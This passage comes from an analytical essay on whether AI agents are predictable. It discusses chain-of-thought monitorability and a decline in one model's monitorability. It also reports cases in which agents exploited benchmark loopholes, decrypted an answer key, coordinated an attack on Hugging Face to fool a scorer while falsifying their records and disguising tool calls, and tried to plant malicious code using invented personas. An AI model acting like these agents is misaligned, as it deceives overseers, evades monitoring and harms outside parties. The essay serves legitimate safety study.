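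On GAIA with Qwen3-32B, the method cut the 95th-percentile time per question by 18%, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. The software used a guess only if it matched the real call exactly, so a wrong guess could waste some computation but could not change what the agent did.

### Forecasting, reading and explaining

Calling an agent predictable could mean that a person can forecast a run before it starts, read the next action in the agent's reasoning shortly before it happens, or explain an action afterwards. A forecaster has the task and prior knowledge of the agent. A reader also has the agent's reasoning up to the action, and someone explaining the action has seen its result as well. People can easily be good at explaining an agent's actions and bad at forecasting them.

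Reading an agent's reasoning is different from forecasting its actions, as an example from chess shows. If Deep Blue had printed its search as it ran, listing the moves it was considering and their current scores, an amateur watching the printout would have seen one move settle at the top of the list. He could have predicted nearly every move this way, just before Deep Blue played it.

The printout would not have made him any better at chess. Without it, he would be back to guessing the move that looked best to him, even in the same position. Predicting Deep Blue's moves from the printout doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, which concerns prediction "without machine aid". He can copy the moves only while Deep Blue is running, so the ability still belongs to the program.

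Reading the printout shifts the difficulty from predicting the move to predicting the printout. In the example of twenty equally likely moves, the observer begins with 4.3 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the printout lets him name the right move 97.5% of the time, as the probe did with the arguments on GAIA once the reasoning was complete, and that the other nineteen moves share the remaining 2.5% equally. Reading it leaves him with about 0.3 bits of uncertainty. The other 4 bits came from the printout, so if he had tried to predict the printout, its contents would have surprised him by at least that much on average.

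A fair test of Vingean unpredictability gives the observer the facts, such as the position on the board, or the user's files and the error message, and leaves him to draw his own conclusions. A chain of thought also contains the conclusions the agent has drawn from those facts. One could object that the chain of thought is just information the observer lacks, like the thermometer that lets the occupant of a room predict when the heating will come on. But a thermometer shows only the temperature, and the occupant can work out the rest for himself.

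An observer would therefore refute Vingean unpredictability if he could forecast an agent's actions from the task alone, because this would show that he could have worked out its choices himself. If he can only read the next action in the agent's reasoning, the agent may still be as far beyond him as Deep Blue is beyond an amateur chess player.

The earliest probes in *SPORK* come closest to forecasting, but each predicts a single call and starts with the results of all the previous calls. Forecasting a whole run is much harder. An observer who named each tool correctly 74.6% of the time, with independent errors, would have only about a 10% chance of getting eight tools in a row right. A real forecaster would do worse unless he could also predict what each tool would return.

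Agents sometimes start a run by writing a plan for all of it, and a reader can learn from it what the agent intends to do much later. But the reader relies on the agent to devise the plan, and the plan can't cover what the agent hasn't yet discovered. For example, an agent that plans to run the tests and fix whatever fails doesn't yet know which tests will fail.

Reading the next action is still valuable for safety, because it gives people a chance to stop the agent. If the reasoning ends with a decision to delete the customer database, an observer can see that he should intervene even if he is less capable than the agent. Deciding whether to intervene is harder when a good action looks bad. The amateur with the printout may have a few seconds to forbid a queen sacrifice. If he trusts his own judgement, he will forbid the winning move, because he knows what Deep Blue is about to play but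 can't tell that the move is good.

Being able to explain an action afterwards is even weaker evidence that it was predictable. A club player can often follow why a winning combination worked even if he couldn't have foreseen it, because checking a line of play is easier than finding it. The explanation can also be wrong. Kasparov, for example, may have mistaken a bug in Deep Blue for deep insight. Readers can make the same mistake with chains of thought, which read like explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to make the model interpretable, an assumption it urges researchers not to make.

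### Reasoning that leaves out its causes

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they look for signs of a mismatch. In 2025, Anthropic gave its reasoning models hard multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model answered wrongly without the clue and correctly with it, the researchers assumed it had used the clue. In these cases, the chain of thought often didn't mention the clue.

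Omissions also occur without planted clues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models justifying contradictory answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give different reasons each time. A consistent belief about the rivers could not have produced both answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

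Unfaithful reasoning mainly undermines explanations of a model's actions and forecasts based on those explanations. In the professor example, the chain of thought may omit the professor but still end with "so the answer is A", and the model then answers A. A reader would predict that answer correctly but be wrong about why the model gave it, and so could not predict what the model would do if the professor favoured B.

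*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that the results had led people to give up on chains of thought too quickly. It makes two criticisms of the clue tests. One is that a model can guess the right answer on a second attempt. When METR asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of questions twice without any clue, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. The other is that the clues were so simple that a model could understand them instantly, without needing to write about them.

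METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts without help. It also wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer outright while others hid it behind a calculation or a puzzle in an email. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR made each model answer immediately. It counted a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time.

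METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. A model given the clue 7 + 8 × 2 might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and wonders what 16 plus 7 is, then answer 23. This reasoning gives a false source for the numbers but shows every step of the calculation, so METR counted it as faithful.

METR applied that definition to 21,272 runs in which the models, two versions of Claude and one of Qwen, had used a clue that needed a chain of thought. In only three runs did a model plausibly fail both to show its steps and to mention the clue, and METR was not sure about those three. METR then asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the prompt, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and 96.2% of those that hadn't. Even when the clue needed no written reasoning,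 o3 detected its use in about 99% of runs.

A detector this accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 of the thousand, nearly all wrongly. METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, because the models often ignored them, and it acknowledges that using a clue on request is a strained proxy for dangerous behaviour. The detector was given the finished answer, so the experiment measured explanation after the fact. It did not measure how much of the reasoning a reader would need to see to predict what the model would do.

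METR's results are about monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing or about to do. Monitorability and faithfulness don't always go together. The model with the invented dream is unfaithful in the strict sense but easy to monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, describes a model that appears faithful but is hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. It also reports that monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a result for Claude or Qwen in 2025 may not hold for other models or later ones.

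### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, but the decline also appears in tests without such an instruction.

In the ordinary tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and another model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a hint had changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra had engaged in reward hacking, meaning it earned a high score by a route the designers did not intend. OpenAI varied whether the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

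When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it generally did better when Astra wrote more. At most lengths it did worse with Astra than with Sol, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less, including more cases where it wrote almost nothing. In two groups of tests, longer reasoning did not close the gap. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the patient.

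The monitor could infer more from Astra's actions than from Sol's. Part of this difference was a real improvement, because in some tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But some of it came from the monitor misjudging Sol, and when the monitor had access to everything, it still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a more basic premise of the argument, that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. It gave Astra competition mathematics problems and made it answer without writing any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take a skilled person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that take about 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the increase is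 even roughly right, many tasks that recently required written reasoning no longer do.

Korbak and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, when they wrote that fewer tasks would satisfy the externalized reasoning property as models learned to do more without writing. This is a problem for the view that reasoning makes agents predictable, because the abilities that would help an agent outperform an observer may also reduce how much it has to write. The property still holds for longer chains of dependent steps, which models have to write out, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal such reasoning within unrelated text.

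The text that remains is also becoming harder to read. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, but it was more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and had more unclear phrases. The institute expected some of these to make sense to a reader with the right context. Those tests covered single replies, but agents usually work through tasks with many steps, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning became less legible later in such tasks. The institute couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

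Training could also make a model's reasoning a worse guide to what it will do. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could be worse, because the model might learn to produce reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects how it reached its decision.

New architectures could weaken the argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing, so a model can take more steps in sequence without writing them down. Several safety experts told the magazine that the precedent worried them more than Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even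 if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

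## The view that agents already find strategies nobody foresaw

Since late 2025, evaluators have repeatedly reported strategies that they had not planned for, even though an agent that works as people do and writes down its reasoning should rarely surprise its testers. A few of these strategies worked better than what the evaluators had in mind. Anyone who thinks that agents are already unpredictable in Vinge's sense can cite these reports, which are good evidence for the first condition, that the observer predicts the actions poorly. The evidence for the third condition, that surprising actions turn out better than expected, is more mixed.

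### An airline's rules and a search test

The mildest case comes from the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where an agent plays a customer-service worker who must follow the company's written policy. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. When a distressed customer asked for such a change, the test's designers expected the agent to refuse.

Claude Opus 4.5 helped the customer by first upgrading their cabin and then moving their flights. The policy allowed every passenger to change cabin, and allowed passengers in the better cabins to change flights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, this solution was legitimate, but the test scored it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it.

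In the model's system card, the technical report published at its release, Anthropic describes the cabin change less favorably, as a loophole leading to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also describes a second loophole, in which the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and it kept using them across several versions that Anthropic tested. It stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any route to a changed flight.

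The unplanned solutions also distorted the scores. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. Anthropic then wrote a corrected version that dealt with the loopholes and several other faults, and on it Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The gap between the models grew from 0.1 to 10.4 points, though the loopholes may explain only part of that change.

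Whether this meets the third condition depends on whose goal the observer has in mind, because the customer did better than the designers expected and the airline did worse. The agent wrote "Wait—this could be a solution!" and set out both steps before acting. Someone reading its chain of thought could therefore have predicted the upgrade, even though the designers had not.

The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected that it was taking a test, identified it as the web-search test BrowseComp, and decrypted the answers.

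Anthropic later rechecked one set of multi-agent BrowseComp results and flagged 11 unintended solutions, some of which may not have involved decryption. When it reran those problems with the leaked material blocked, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. An observer who had predicted success on those eight would have been right about the outcome both times but wrong about the method at least once. The three lost answers lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, which implies that the 11 made up less than 1% of the questions.

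### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI instructed the agents not to use other approaches and intended to keep them completely isolated from one another. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

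In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation.

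Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a general way to produce the answers, so they did not need the attack to get them. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted the answer keys. She had not expected so much communication, agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, or efforts to falsify the records of their runs. She writes that the typical reward hack known six months earlier was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

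Her mistakes are unusually good evidence of unpredictability. She already knew that the attack had happened and only had to explain it, yet she still misjudged what the agents were trying to achieve.

The evidence that the strategy worked is weaker. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But they found little that helped them fool the scorer, and most of the activity against Hugging Face died down. They were also wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they had obtained their answers. Submitting the answers might therefore have been enough, which would make the most surprising part of the plan unnecessary.

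Individual agents became much easier to predict once the message board existed. Of the 533 agents active on it as the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined in. An observer reading the board on 11 July could have predicted what a newcomer would do. A week earlier, the same observer would have had little reason to imagine the board, unless they knew that agents had been using similar ones in training since May, as OpenAI later disclosed.

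Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that they may not have caught all of the agents' mistakes, and that the agents may have made the behaviour look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. The institute had given agents challenges on simulated computer networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is especially useful because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

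In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute says that such attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm, though in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

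The institute did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. It had considered and accepted the risks of internet access for earlier models, but did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Some agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe no permitted solution existed. Those instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because other agents had everything they needed and still went beyond the task.

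Predicting that every run would stay within its limits would have been right 92% of the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that exceeded the limits, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none. Knowing which model was running would therefore have improved a forecast considerably, but it would not have been enough to predict that an agent would invent a fellow programmer.

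These actions meet the first condition, but the failed attempts do not support the third, because someone who expected them to fail would have been right. A surprising action can matter a great deal for safety without showing that the agent understood something the observer missed.

### When mathematicians can foresee success

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because mathematicians know what counts as a solution, can have access to the same published knowledge as the agent, and can use software to check a proof without having to judge whether its author used an acceptable method.

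In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better, so that the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

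In a simplified version of the proof, Alon, Bloom and colleagues show that some arrangements of n points produce at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports the mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that the new arrangement gains about 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.014, which is small but enough to refute the conjecture.

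According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the solution came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. In a comment published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon called the answer surprising and noted that the proof used "fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory". The tools were part of the surprise because the problem is in geometry. Number theory already had some connection to it, though, since counting unit distances in Erdős's grid involves finding how many ways a number can be written as a sum of two squares.

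In this case, experts had foreseen neither the answer nor the method. It would match the chess example only if they had been confident that the agent would succeed but unable to say how. FrontierMath Tier 4 seems a more promising candidate. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, describes its problems as research-level mathematics. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. At that rate, one can expect the model to solve a typical problem almost as confidently as a weak player expects to lose to a champion. But Tier 4 grades only final answers, so we can't tell from the score whether the problem writers would have foreseen the model's methods.

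Epoch's set of Erdős problems is more informative about methods. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

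Astra failed in 66 of its 68 attempts, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been wrong only about the two that produced new mathematics. Its success on this set was therefore not predictable in the way a champion's victory is.

One of the two solutions also contradicted what the people who posed the problem had suspected. Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that no two points joined by a line, called an edge, have the same colour. It concerns infinite networks in which any part with n points can be coloured this way with only two colours after removing at most f(n) edges, where f grows extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grew. Astra proved that three colours are always sufficient if f grows slowly enough.

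The argument is elementary. It removes a few edges at a time, eliminating longer and longer loops with an odd number of edges, until two colours are enough. It then restores the edges in stages, using the third colour only in carefully controlled places. Mathematicians can follow it, but nobody had found it before.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra more than once on the same problems, with varying budgets and settings. These attempts don't count towards the benchmark score, but they give the best evidence on whether success can be predictable while the method isn't:

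| Problem | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

After watching several successful attempts at problem 126, an observer could reasonably have expected the next one to succeed, but could not have relied on an earlier proof to predict the argument the next one would use. The four proofs use three different arguments, so only one of the six possible pairs shares an argument, and two proofs picked at random would match only one time in six. For problem 74, six proofs use three arguments, and the chance of a match is between 20% and 40%, depending on how the proofs divide among the arguments.

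Some of this variety presumably arises because language models choose their words partly at random. But random variation alone would resemble RandomBlue, whose moves don't reliably win. Here every argument was a valid proof. Varied arguments that are all valid are closer to what Vinge's idea requires than anything in the hacking cases.

There are three reasons for caution. Adamczewski and Bloom based their count of distinct arguments on what they call a superficial first look. The changes in settings may have encouraged different approaches. Most importantly, nobody asked mathematicians to predict the methods beforehand, and a specialist might have listed all three arguments as plausible. Bloom and his co-author warn that even a famous open problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known technique.

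The pattern was different on problem 1. Astra's two successful attempts used essentially the same argument, but its other two attempts failed, so an observer would have been less sure of success there than on problem 126.

Mathematicians still need time to digest the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and they now have more to examine. Epoch AI's running record of the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

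### The precedent of move 37

The best-known example of a machine's surprising strategy comes from a five-game match of the board game Go, played in March 2016 between AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professional commentators did not expect one, and some initially wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

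AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it improved by playing against itself, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. For move 37, its estimate was about one in ten thousand, or about 13.3 bits of surprise by the measure used for Deep Blue's moves.

Move 37 meets the first condition, and AlphaGo's results make it reasonable to think the move was good. But the second condition, that the observer predicts the outcome better than the actions, was not obviously met when the match began, since Lee had expected to win comfortably. Observers gained confidence in AlphaGo as it won more games, much as the repeated attempts at problem 126 would have given them confidence in Astra.

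The proofs resemble move 37 more closely than the attacks do, because they reached an agreed goal under agreed rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside the limits their evaluators had assumed. Surprising someone this way takes less skill than finding a better move in a position the other player can see.

### The runs that nobody writes up

In most of these cases, observers already knew the agent's goal, such as meeting a customer's request, raising a test score or finding a proof, and were surprised by how the agent pursued it. The usual method was also usually unavailable. The airline's policy appeared to rule out what the customer wanted, many of the hacking tasks were impossible or looked it, and nobody knew how to solve the Erdős problems. BrowseComp is a partial exception, since the agents could answer most of the flagged questions without the leaked material. These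 examples therefore give little reason to expect an agent to surprise anyone when the usual way of doing a task works.

These cases also don't establish how often surprises happen. People write up runs they find interesting, so they tend to leave out those in which an agent repairs a program in the usual way. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's similar complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Even in the ExploitGym runs, the 1,200 agents that communicated were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

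This is a particular problem for the third condition, which depends on how surprising actions turn out on average. Suppose evaluators watch 10,000 runs, and in 100 of them the agent tries something nobody expected. Those attempts succeed 20 times. If the evaluators publish ten of the successes and two of the failures, surprising strategies will appear to succeed 83% of the time, when the real rate is 20%. If the usual approach would have worked half the time, the surprising strategies did worse than it, but the published cases make them look much better.

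The Erdős benchmark avoids much of this problem, because its creators fixed the list of conjectures in advance and counted every attempt in the main run. They made at least two attempts on 56 of the further conjectures that Astra failed to solve, for a total of 172 unsuccessful attempts. But a count of solutions can't measure how often a method surprised anyone. To measure that, evaluators would have to write down the strategies they expected before each run and report every departure, including dull and failed ones.

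Published cases can also understate how often agents depart from what people expect, because evaluators can only report the unusual strategies they notice. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of their transcripts contained tool calls in which the agent had disguised what it was doing. The examples they caught were small and obvious, and they could not rule out subtler ones. AI Security Institute staff discovered their own incident through general security monitoring, because they had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked. The institute is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

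## The view that steps are predictable and success is not

Most runs contain no strange strategies. When an agent repairs a program, an observer could have guessed most of its steps beforehand but may still have little idea whether the repair will work. This is the inverted pattern, as with the cook making a first soufflé. If it is typical of current agents, they fail the second condition for Vingean unpredictability, because observers can predict their steps better than their outcomes.

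### How small risks add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The observer has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether any one step will go right, but 0.95 bits about whether the run will succeed, close to the maximum of 1 bit.

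Forecasting the run also requires knowing the agent's per-step reliability very precisely. An agent that is 98% reliable per step succeeds on the run 13% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. Someone would have to watch hundreds of steps to tell these agents apart.

An observer can predict an agent's next step without knowing whether the agent will get it right. For example, the observer may correctly expect the agent to edit the date parser but not know whether the edit will contain a mistake. Success can depend on finer details than the observer tried to predict.

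The arithmetic is too pessimistic for agents that can notice and repair their mistakes. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, criticise existing methods for assuming that uncertainty only accumulates during a run. When a flight-booking agent asks the customer which dates suit them, the run gets longer but its outcome becomes more certain. So we need data to find out how quickly success declines on longer tasks.

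### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR measures this decline by giving people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. These lengths describe how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people.

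The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. So it still fails about 20% of the time on tasks of about three hours, which are less than a fifth as long as the tasks it completes half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model to compare such figures with. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that the task contains. If λ is that failure rate, the agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), as a radioactive atom survives for time t. The length at which success falls to p is then −ln(p)/λ. The unknown λ cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

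80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

The ratio is about a third because, if three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is 40% shorter, and the true gap may be wider because 16 hours is a lower bound.

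The same shortfall appears in other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where a constant rate predicts 19. Ord thought this difference was within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across its models. Claude Opus 4.6 is further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes instead of nearly 4 hours.

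Part of the shortfall may come from METR's method. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails a trivial task, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it completed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

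Errors in the human times also lower 80% horizons, and METR estimates that a fifth of individual timings are off by more than a factor of three. After METR adjusted for these errors, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 17–20% of its 50% horizon across four versions of the curve, still well below 32%. The adjustment is very uncertain, but timing errors probably don't explain the whole shortfall.

### Differences between tasks of equal length

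Two tasks that each take a person four hours may not be equally hard for an agent. One might involve writing a lot of routine code, while the other depends on finding a single obscure fault. Averaging over both kinds can produce a low 80% horizon even if the failure rate is constant within every task.

For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent's success rate halves with every 4 hours of task length on the hard ones and every 172 hours on the easy ones. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 2 hours 50 minutes and 50% at 16 hours, close to the figures for Mythos Preview. Hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and easy tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths.

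At 16 hours, this agent completes 94% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones. An observer who can't tell which tasks are easy has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, while one who can has only 0.34 bits. Most of the first observer's uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing which tasks are hard, rather than from chance during the run.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. He gave up the constant-rate model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that let the failure rate change during a task. For every AI model, the fitted rate fell as the task went on. This would help an observer watching a run, since an agent that had got through the early part would be less likely to fail later.

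*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon data cannot support this conclusion. When a curve of the type METR uses has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, as Mythos Preview's does, the failure rate within each task could be constant, falling or rising, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve in all three cases.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On this account, agents fail long tasks because those tasks tend to be harder, not because risk accumulates over the steps. The 100-step arithmetic could then be the wrong explanation for agents' failures.

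### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

The curve is poorly constrained at its far end. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. A model's success or failure on one of them can change its estimated horizon a lot, and METR had no tasks over 30 hours to show where the curve falls. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, with METR's interval for its 50% horizon running from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

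METR released an updated chart in November 2026 that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure and the older 80% horizons come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs help separate chance from differences between tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its 50% horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only its average success rate would have given it even odds on every task, although the result was apparently settled for most of them.

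But "always" here means in all of about six attempts, the number METR normally runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all six 53% of the time.

Zhao cites two other results based on METR's data. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated that requiring an agent to complete a task four times out of four shortened the 50% horizon for task length by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

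If every task were either always or never solved, requiring four successes would not change the horizon. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk as one attempt at a four-hour task, so requiring four successes should cut the horizon to a quarter. The measured drop is smaller, which suggests that the outcome depends even more on the task than in the example with two kinds of task.

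It could also mean that the failure rate rises during a task, perhaps because errors compound, or that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Zhao's tests favoured these explanations for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the tests did not clearly favour them for any of ten leading models. Deciding between the explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

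In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models fail. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into bias, which is the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Suppose one agent's code always fails the same three of ten tests, and another's passes each test 70% of the time at random. Both fail 30% of the tests on average. The first agent's error is all bias, while the second's squared error of 0.30 is 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so variance makes up 70% of its error.

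Hägele and colleagues found that the inconsistent share of errors in the 2025 models they tested increased with longer reasoning and more actions. Among runs of the same programming task, those with more actions than usual also had more inconsistent errors, even though their scores were similar. So the fact that harder tasks take longer can't fully explain the result.

This measure is different from unpredictability. For the example agent that passes tests at random, the inconsistent share of error always equals the pass rate. If the agent passed each test 97% of the time, 97% of its error would be inconsistent, but an observer who always predicted a pass would be right 97% of the time. High inconsistency means that the remaining failures are hard to foresee, even if they are too rare to make the outcome uncertain.

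### Agents that forecast their own success

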